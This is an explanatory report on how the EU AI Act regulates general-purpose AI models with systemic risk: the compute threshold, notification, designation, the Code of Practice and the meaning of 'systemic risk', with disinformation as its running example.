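# Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, and the place of disinformation among them

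## Background: general-purpose models and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. Most of it deals with finished AI products and their uses. Its fifth chapter deals with the large models inside those products, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral. Companies that develop the most capable of these models must also examine whether a model could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls a "systemic risk", and reduce that risk. Disinformation is one of the harms the legislators had in mind.

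The legislators put disinformation in a recital, however, and not in an article. Recitals are numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that give the legislators' reasons for it. They are not binding on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the Act's 2026 amendments. How much a company must do about disinformation therefore depends partly on how the recital is used to interpret some very general articles.

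### Models and systems

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels of risk for AI products, which the Act calls "AI systems". The highest level covers nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation and deception. The second covers high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, which are lawful under strict conditions. The third covers systems with transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The fourth covers all other systems, for which there are no obligations. When the Commission prepared its proposal, it expected about 85% of systems to fall into this group.

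The European Commission, quoting recital 97 of the Act in its answers to common questions, describes AI models as essential components of AI systems that need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. Its provider is the company or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, even free of charge.

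ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI has built on a general-purpose AI model, GPT, by adding a chat window, a search function and filters. If a small firm buys access to the same model and makes a tool that drafts campaign emails for political parties, that tool is a second system. The firm is the tool's provider, while OpenAI remains the provider of the model. If the tool produces thousands of false claims about a candidate, the rules for systems apply to the firm's conduct, along with any other relevant law. Chapter V covers whether OpenAI had examined and limited the model's usefulness for producing such claims, provided that the model belongs to the most capable class.

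AI agents carry out tasks with tools and little supervision. The Commission treats a typical agent as a system containing at least one general-purpose model, so the rules for AI systems and the rules for general-purpose models both apply.

### How the models came into the Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. It classified systems by their intended purpose, which works for a program built to sort CVs but works badly for a model that can sort CVs, write software and draft propaganda. The developer of such a model could truthfully declare no high-risk purpose. The firms building on it would then carry the duties without knowing how the developer had trained or tested it.

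According to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the legislators filled this gap in the context of generative AI's spread. The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 made the matter urgent, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had already been working on rules for "general purpose AI systems" earlier that year. It adopted its position within a week of the release. Its text would have extended the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones, but only after the Commission had adopted an implementing act, a binding measure that puts an EU law into practice. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and wrote duties for "foundation models" directly into its version.

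The final negotiations nearly failed over the rules for foundation models. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated an informal paper opposing binding rules for these models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with standards to follow later. The compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties and added codes of practice to specify them in detail. Neither the Council nor the Parliament had asked for such codes in its own position, so the idea probably came from the three governments' paper, though no public record of the negotiations confirms this. The resulting chapter has short articles and broad duties, and leaves most of the detail to a later document.

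### Two levels of duty

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, including the evaluation results, and give this documentation to the authorities on request. It must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

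Providers are exempt from the first two of these duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights and the information on its architecture and use public. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary.

None of this requires a provider to find out whether its model is dangerous. If someone runs an influence campaign on an ordinary general-purpose model, Article 53 does not require the provider to have foreseen it. That duty applies only at the second level, to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models" from here on). The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this class once its training uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models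 with an equivalent impact.

Providers of these models owe everything in Article 53, without the open-source exception, and four further things under Article 55:

- They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including the sources of those risks.
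- They must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* adds a duty to notify the Commission that such a model exists.

The second of the four duties matters most for disinformation because it covers risks from a model's development, its placing on the market and its use. Disinformation mostly comes from how people use a model after its release, so a duty limited to the developer's own conduct would not have covered it. However, Article 55 does not list the risks or specify how much testing is enough.

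### The AI Office and the Code of Practice

The Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, as part of its department for digital policy rather than as a separate agency. Under Article 3(47), a reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission, so the Office's legal powers are the Commission's. The Commission, not national authorities, has exclusive power to enforce Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models.

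One of the Office's tasks is to get codes of practice written. According to recital 116, these codes should help establish a taxonomy of systemic risks at Union level and focus on specific measures for assessing and mitigating them. This is a lot to entrust to a voluntary document, because the choice of risks largely determines what providers will test for.

Work on the first code began in September 2024, with nearly 1,000 people at the opening meeting. Thirteen independent experts, appointed by the AI Office as chairs and vice-chairs, wrote three public drafts and took comments on each from companies, researchers and civil society groups. The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. The European Commission explains that the chapters on transparency and copyright cover the duties in Article 53, while the third and last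 chapter, on safety and security, concerns only the small number of providers under Article 55.

The transparency chapter mostly sets out administrative procedures for meeting the law's requirements. Signatories keep their model documentation for ten years and answer a downstream firm's request for information within fourteen days, except in exceptional circumstances. The safety and security chapter is more ambitious. Its ten commitments include writing a framework for managing systemic risks and sending a report to the AI Office before each model goes on the market.

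Signing the *Code of Practice* gives a provider only a limited legal benefit. Signing is voluntary, but the duties behind the Code are binding. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. However, the Code's opening objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A provider that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

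Under Articles 40 and 55(2), a provider gains a "presumption of conformity" only by following a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The term comes from EU product law, where a manufacturer that follows such a standard counts as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. Legal commentary sometimes mistakenly extends the presumption to signatories of the Code. No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models, so no provider of one has the presumption at present. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission had not yet requested such a standard. A company that has followed every measure in the Code could still be in breach of Article 55, for example because it overlooked a systemic risk that the Code leaves to its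 judgement.

The European Parliament and Council confirmed this reading in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus. It removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the Union. According to Recital 41, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and publishes the result.

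After the change, Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still mention an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. Recital 41 addresses this by allowing providers to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". (Its citation of Article 54(2) must be an error for 55(2), since Article 54 is about authorised representatives.) The July 2025 Code meets that condition, because the Commission and the Board both published favourable assessments on 1 August 2025.

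### Dates, and what the AI Omnibus changed

| Date | Effect for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with no duties yet for model providers |
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement begins, and the Commission can fine model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply too |

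The Commission therefore could not fine providers for neglecting the duties during the first year they applied. The last row still matters at the end of 2026, because a model that went on sale in spring 2025 and is still on offer has until August 2027 to comply, even if a newer model from the same company has had to comply since its first day on sale.

The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the general application date. It is best known for delaying the rules for high-risk systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The legislators did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. They left Articles 51 to 55, the article on fines for model providers, and the dates in the table unchanged.

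Apart from the rules on codes, the change that most affects model providers is the AI Office's wider role in supervising their products. The AI Office already supervised systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The European Parliament and Council extended this to systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider, with exceptions for some sensitive sectors, and to AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. In the earlier example, the AI Office would supervise both the GPT model and ChatGPT. A national authority would still supervise the campaign e-mail tool, but it has no power to enforce the model provider's duties.

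### Disinformation, misinformation and influence operations

The Act does not define disinformation. The Commission defined it and related terms in its European Democracy Action Plan, a policy paper of December 2020. The plan defines misinformation as false or misleading content that people share without harmful intent, though its effects can still be harmful. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive, or for economic or political gain, and that may cause public harm. An influence operation is a coordinated effort by domestic or foreign actors to influence an audience by deceptive means, which can include suppressing independent sources of information.

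Misinformation and disinformation may have identical content, but they differ in the intent of whoever spreads it. A voter who passes on a chatbot's wrong election date in good faith is spreading misinformation, while a political consultant who orders ten thousand posts with the same date to keep people at home is spreading disinformation. A developer who tests a model before release sees the same sentence in both cases and has to guess the intent of the people who will use the model.

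Influence operations are even harder to recognise from a model's output, because the deception can lie entirely in who seems to be speaking. For example, an operation can use several hundred invented citizens to post carefully chosen but accurate news stories, in which a fact-checker would find no errors.

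## How a model is classified as carrying systemic risk

Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model is classified as carrying systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Under Article 3(64), capabilities are high-impact if they are at least equal to those of the most advanced models of this kind.

In practice, the first route depends on the presumption at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *Article 51* uses training compute, the cumulative number of FLOP used to train a model.

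### Why the law counts operations

*Recital 111* explains that the Act could not simply require a test of capability, because a model's full range of abilities may become clear only after its release, when people start to use it. The recital describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. It calls the 10^25 threshold "initial" and says the Commission should adjust it over time and supplement it with benchmarks.

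Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the use of training compute as a first filter. Compute correlates with capabilities and risks, a developer can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They consider it the most suitable metric at present for identifying models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. The number of operations cannot show whether a model writes persuasive lies, but it does not have to, because the provider must find that out afterwards under Article 55.

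Most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to the guidelines, the Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "high-impact" to change as models improve. This creates a difficulty with the 10^25 threshold, which stays fixed until the Commission changes it.

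### Estimating a model's training compute

For a large language model of the "dense" kind, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the European Commission gives a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, on which it trains. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

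For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimated training compute is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, which is below the threshold of 10^25. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the estimate is about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^25 |
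|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | far below |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | below |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | about level |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | above |

The middle rows show that the same 70-billion-parameter model can fall below the threshold or reach it, depending on how much text its developer trains it on. For "mixture of experts" models, using the full parameter count in the formula would overstate the compute, because these models use only some of their parameters for each token.

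A provider can also estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a little over three weeks.

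Either way, the estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%. A provider that used slightly more than 10^25 can report 8 × 10^24 and still be within that margin. The provider must document its assumptions and the uncertainty.

### Which compute counts

The threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, and the European Commission asks providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This covers the main training run, fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer has a model write 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

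Later training can therefore take a model over the threshold. The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model above could do this by using another 4 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to the score for each attempt.

Providers can leave out computation that did not directly improve the model, such as safety tests, failed experiments whose results the developer discarded, and the training of auxiliary models that score answers. In distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model, they can also leave out the computation that trained the parent. The computation that produced the parent's answers still counts towards the smaller model's total if those answers are private.

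Under this last exclusion, a company could distil a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations into one with a total of 10^24, and the smaller model might be far more capable than one would expect from that total. It is less clear how the exclusion applies if the same company made both models, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops downstream of a large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission also mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw.

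### Notification and rebuttal

A provider's duties begin as soon as its model meets the condition, without any decision by the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will.

A provider usually knows that its model will pass the threshold before it does. Training on this scale requires a company to reserve chips well in advance, so the European Commission expects it to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two-week notification period begins then. If it is below, the provider must keep track of the model's compute throughout its life in case later training takes it past the threshold. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.

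With its notification, the provider may argue in either of two ways that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.

One option for the provider is to argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite its compute. It then has to supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the developer of a mediocre model at 1.2 × 10^25 has a better chance than the developer of one at 10^26.

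A provider can also concede the capabilities and argue that the model still presents no systemic risk. The Commission rules out the argument that the provider has already made the model safe. For example, a provider could not avoid the classification by showing that its filters block requests for election propaganda. It can use the filters later, as part of the risk mitigation that Article 55 requires.

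If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider's duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the information turns out to have been seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

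### Designation by the Commission

Under the second route, the Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk even if it meets no threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90(1)(a), the panel may issue such an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The alert does not oblige the Commission to designate the model. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required, and that provider risks a fine.

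For an ordinary designation, the Commission must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. Several concern the model itself: its parameter count, the size or quality of its training data, its compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its benchmark results, including its autonomy and the tools it can use. The other two are the number of registered end-users and whether the model has a high impact on the internal market "due to its reach". The Act presumes such an impact once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union.

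Passing 10,000 business users settles one of the seven criteria in advance, but it does not automatically classify a model as carrying systemic risk. The Commission must still decide on the model as a whole.

The provider of a designated model takes on its duties when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider may ask for a reassessment, giving objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least six more months before asking again. Article 52 has no comparable procedure for a model classified through the compute presumption, and the provider of such a model presents its arguments against classification with the notification. A model that was among the most advanced in 2025 may therefore remain classified as carrying systemic risk after dozens of others have surpassed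 it.

### Reach as a reason for designation

The criteria on spread are especially relevant to false information. In October 2025 the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, released six studies by outside experts on how to categorise models and assess their risks (European Commission, 2025). In one of them, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue that a widely used model can do harm without being among the most advanced. If a chatbot gives slightly misleading answers about climate change, the effect on one user is small, but across millions of users it could shift what a society believes. The researchers think that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that the risks it creates are "almost certainly materialising right now".

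They define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, which includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who only reads an AI-generated article. They exclude such readers because almost every internet user has seen the output of the major models, so a measure that included them all would be useless. However, the definition fits misinformation much better than disinformation, because a propagandist who uses a model to write posts that a million people read adds only one person to the model's reach.

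Even direct use is hard to measure. Downloads and press coverage are poor indicators of how many people use a model, and surveys fail because most people do not know which model is behind the product they use. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that companies offering access to models report monthly user numbers for each one, above some minimum size. When a company sells access to programmers, those who build apps with it should report too, because a single app may have thousands of users. The threshold for reach would probably be in the millions of users.

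They leave open whether the Commission could require such reports under the Act. It is also legally unclear whether a model can be designated for its reach alone. Article 51 allows designation for "capabilities or an impact", but the Act's definition of systemic risk ties the risk to high-impact capabilities.

### Modified models

Many companies adapt models trained by others, but the Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. The European Commission considers the company a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission uses whether the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

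If the original model was classified as carrying systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The company that modified it must then notify the Commission and take on the full duties for such models. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

For the 405-billion-parameter model above, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, more than the threshold for a new systemic-risk model. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is instead a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is much stricter in this example.

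The Commission acknowledges that very few modifications come near either figure. Suppose a political consultancy fine-tunes the 405-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of partisan writing. This takes about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/150,000 of the original compute. So the consultancy does not become the model's provider, and the company that trained the original keeps the duty to assess systemic risk.

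That is probably the right place for it, since the consultancy could hardly evaluate a frontier model. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. A developer can use a small amount of data to train a model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the original provider has no control over this if the model's weights are public.

### Why open-source release gives no exemption

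Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from documentation requirements, and Article 54(6) exempts those outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Providers lose these exemptions once a model is classified as carrying systemic risk. The European Commission gives two reasons for the exemptions, both from recital 102: open models contribute to research and growth, and publishing a model's parameters, architecture and instructions for use already provides a high level of transparency.

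Transparency of this kind can reasonably replace a technical file, but it cannot replace testing whether the model is dangerous, so Article 55 has no open-source exception. Releasing the weights can also make the remaining duties harder to fulfil. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can block an account that produces fake news sites, but once the weights are public, it cannot see who is using the copies or withdraw them.

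The open-source exemption is narrow even for models below the systemic-risk threshold. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of monthly users. The Commission does accept proportionate safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

According to the unofficial copy of the Code of Practice that Zacherl maintains, signatories commit to protecting a model against theft only until they make its parameters available for download. Their commitments to assess and limit systemic risk do not end at that point.

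### The dispute over the threshold

By mid-2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* for the regulatory news service MLex. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a rebuttal mechanism. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. The number of providers is smaller because one company can have several such models.

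The best argument for raising the threshold is that the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models, and a model that barely exceeds a threshold from 2023 is unlikely to match the best models of late 2026. Its provider can try to rebut the presumption, but the Act treats rebuttal as an exception, which makes it a poor way to handle a large group of models. Keeping the current threshold would also require the AI Office to spend time on models that pose little risk compared with those at the frontier.

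The argument against raising the threshold is that a model does not become less harmful when better models appear. If it could run a convincing network of false accounts when it was new, it still can. Developers also get more capability from the same amount of compute as their methods improve, so a new model trained with 10^25 operations is likely to be more capable than an older one trained with the same amount. Recital 111 mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason to adjust the threshold but does not specify whether to raise or lower it. The threshold should rise if the aim is to single out the most advanced models, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to catch every model above a certain level of danger.

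Other critics object to using compute as a measure, wherever the threshold is set. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), greater efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning undermine the threshold. The think tank CERRE argues in *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation* that rules based on compute risk locking in particular technologies and business models, and may not reliably reflect the level of risk.

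Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose keeping a compute threshold but reviewing it regularly, with ongoing assessment by regulators and expert groups. They also propose that providers give notice when they commit the resources for pre-training, and they want the law to state more clearly how certain a provider must be that its model will exceed the threshold.

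Another study in the same *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring capability more directly. It takes models' scores on a diverse set of existing benchmarks and applies principal components analysis, a statistical technique that reduces many correlated scores to a few underlying ones. The Commission could use the resulting measure of general capability to identify models at the frontier.

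The two proposals are compatible. A provider can estimate compute before training begins, but benchmarks require a model to test. Benchmarks are better evidence once the model is finished, although developers can train a model to do well on a known test. Using compute for early notice and benchmarks for the final classification would also match what the legislators described in Recital 111.

### Whether the Commission has acted

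The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a measure that amends limited parts of an EU law without a full legislative procedure. Article 51(3) requires it to do so "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. This wording gives the Commission considerable room for judgement.

The Commission planned to brief the member states on the subject in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note from February 2026 that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The Commission had given the criteria for systemic risk lower priority, but it was unclear whether this meant postponing them beyond 2026. In April the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi. No delegated act changing the threshold was known by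 early December 2026.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but sets no date for the first version. The European Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the AI Office has received information from providers and held technical discussions with them since 2025. However, a researcher outside the AI Office who finds a model being used in an influence operation may have to guess from estimates of its compute whether its provider had any duty to assess that risk.

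### Models that are not "general-purpose"

Both routes in Article 51 apply only to general-purpose models, so a powerful and risky model that is not general-purpose falls outside them. As a rough test, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. This test can wrongly include or exclude a model, because the legal criterion is whether the model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

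Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, apply this test to ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, though they describe these ratings as subjective. Other researchers doubt that current biological models add much real-world risk.

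ESM3 does many things with proteins but produces no human language, and the Commission's examples of models outside the rules include those that only model physical systems. ESM3 therefore probably fails the first condition, which would also prevent the Commission from designating it. This is odd, because Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output for the Commission to consider.

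Qureshi and colleagues also report that the smallest version, which is free to download, took 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train. This appears to be a mistake, because the rule of thumb gives about 6.5 × 10^21 for its 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report. The published figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version better, so the small model probably fails the compute part of the test as well. Qureshi and colleagues recommend that the Commission interpret "generality" more broadly, designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines, all of which it could do without amending the Act.

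Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models, which excludes some tools for disinformation. A text-to-video model can count as general-purpose, and so fall under Article 55 if it is advanced enough. A model that only turns text into speech does not count, even if it was trained with 10^24 operations, because the European Commission considers its range of tasks too narrow. If someone uses such a model to fake a recording of a politician, its developer had no duty under Article 55 to assess that risk beforehand.

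## What the Act counts as a systemic risk

The provider of a systemic-risk model must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which Article 3(65) defines by three conditions. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model's developer, through the firms that build on the model, to the people who use their products.

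Lawyers read several parts of this sentence differently. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a paper in which Theodoros Karathanasis criticises unclear and redundant terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact". The new *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* sets out competing interpretations of the whole chapter on these models. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

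### Specific to high-impact capabilities

The word "specific" narrows the definition most. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes three ways to read the word.

On the strictest reading of "specific", the whole category of risk must be absent from less advanced models. Very little would then qualify, since older models can already give some help with cyberattacks, disinformation and even bioterrorism. On the loosest reading, the risk only has to come from something the most advanced models can do, such as writing text, even if older models can do it too. Almost any harm from AI-generated text could then qualify. Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, and on the middle reading that combination must be significantly greater for the most advanced models than for the rest.

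Hacker and colleagues would prefer the loosest reading but conclude that the middle one fits the law best. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if those capabilities included ordinary text generation. The Commission's guidelines also treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models.

On the middle reading, help with cyberattacks counts as a systemic risk if a frontier model finds and exploits software flaws that older models miss. Fake sexual images of real people are a serious and widespread harm, but they may not count, because image models far from the frontier already produce them and the newest models may add little to the harm.

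False answers are a harder case. One study that Hacker and colleagues cite found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor GPT-4, and other research finds lower rates in larger and newer models. By that measure, the risk is greater in older models. But an advanced model may word a false answer more convincingly and attach sources that look right, so people may be more likely to act on it. A provider therefore has to compare the likely harm, not just the error rates.

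The comparison also changes over time. When ordinary models catch up, a risk is no longer specific to the best ones, even if it is no smaller. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem", and add that it is unclear which models are the "most advanced" when progress stalls. A model can remain classified as posing systemic risk long after others have overtaken it, so its provider could still have all the duties when few of the model's risks meet the definition.

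Hacker and colleagues also use the definition to interpret Article 51. In their view, a model with high-impact capabilities should not be classified as a systemic-risk model if it poses no such risk, for example because its safeguards are nearly perfect. The Commission, however, does not accept safeguards as a reason against classification.

### A significant impact on the Union market

Read narrowly, this condition covers only economic effects. The Act's legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules for the internal market, and much of the Act is modelled on product-safety law. An attack that shuts down payment systems for a week would easily meet the condition. A model that spreads false claims about people's private lives might not, because the harm to those people is hard to express in market terms.

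Hacker and colleagues favour a broader reading, in which the Union market is a legal order and fundamental rights are among the rules that constitute it. Article 1(1) lists the protection of those rights among the Act's aims, and Article 3(65) covers a market impact that is "due to" negative effects on them. They concede that this wording is not conclusive, because a market impact still has to be shown. The Act's legal basis does not prove the narrow reading either, because the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the same basis, and a risk can be systemic under that law without a market impact.

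Some summaries of the definition avoid the problem by treating market impact as one of several alternatives. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), for example, describes systemic risks as having significant effects on the EU market "or" on health, safety, rights and society. In the Act, the effects on health or rights are instead a cause of the market impact.

The difference may matter less in practice, since most large social harms have economic effects. For example, if many employers use biased software to select applicants, they overlook suitable workers, and biased credit scoring keeps people from borrowing. The word "Union" probably excludes more cases. Using a model to mislead voters outside the EU, with no effect inside it, does not meet the condition.

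### Reach or negative effects

The market impact can come from a model's reach or from its negative effects, such as those on health. Harms that are small for each person can qualify through reach if they affect very many people, as with slightly wrong medical advice from a chatbot with a hundred million users. The same advice from a specialist tool with a few hundred users would have to qualify through its effects on health, which would probably be too small. Wide reach alone is not enough, because the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities.

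Because the Act covers "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects, a provider cannot wait for an accident. The provider of a model that is strong in chemistry, for example, has to consider that someone may ask for help with a poison. The definition excludes harms that no careful provider could have predicted, and usually also isolated harms, even grave ones. ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children, but Hacker and colleagues would not call this systemic as long as such cases remain exceptional. "Society as a whole" is the broadest item on the list and can cover harms without an identifiable victim, such as a general loss of trust in the news.

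### Spread across the value chain

This condition concerns risks that pass from a model to the products companies build on it. If a leading model is biased against some group, that bias can carry over to a recruitment firm, a bank and a social network that all use the model. Hacker and colleagues call this "vertical" diffusion, as opposed to the "horizontal" spread of content among the users of a platform. If a bank connected its chatbot to an outdated database and the chatbot quoted the wrong fees, the condition would not be met, because the fault would be confined to that one product.

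It is less clear what has to spread. In Article 3(65), the phrase "can be propagated at scale across the value chain" most naturally describes the risk, while the Code of Practice applies it to the risk's impact. A risk and its impact can spread differently, because the harm from a dangerous capability may spread in ways unrelated to the value chain.

### The wider list in recital 110

The list of risks in Recital 110 is much broader than the definition. It begins with major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then adds risks that "international approaches" have identified, including help with weapons and cyberattacks, models that copy themselves or train other models, interference with critical infrastructure, bias and discrimination, loss of privacy, and disinformation.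 The last item is a chain reaction that could affect a whole city or community.

The recital mentions neither the Union market nor the most advanced models. It includes the risks that bias poses to individuals as well as to communities and societies. Many of the listed risks, such as discriminatory text, also exist in far less advanced models.

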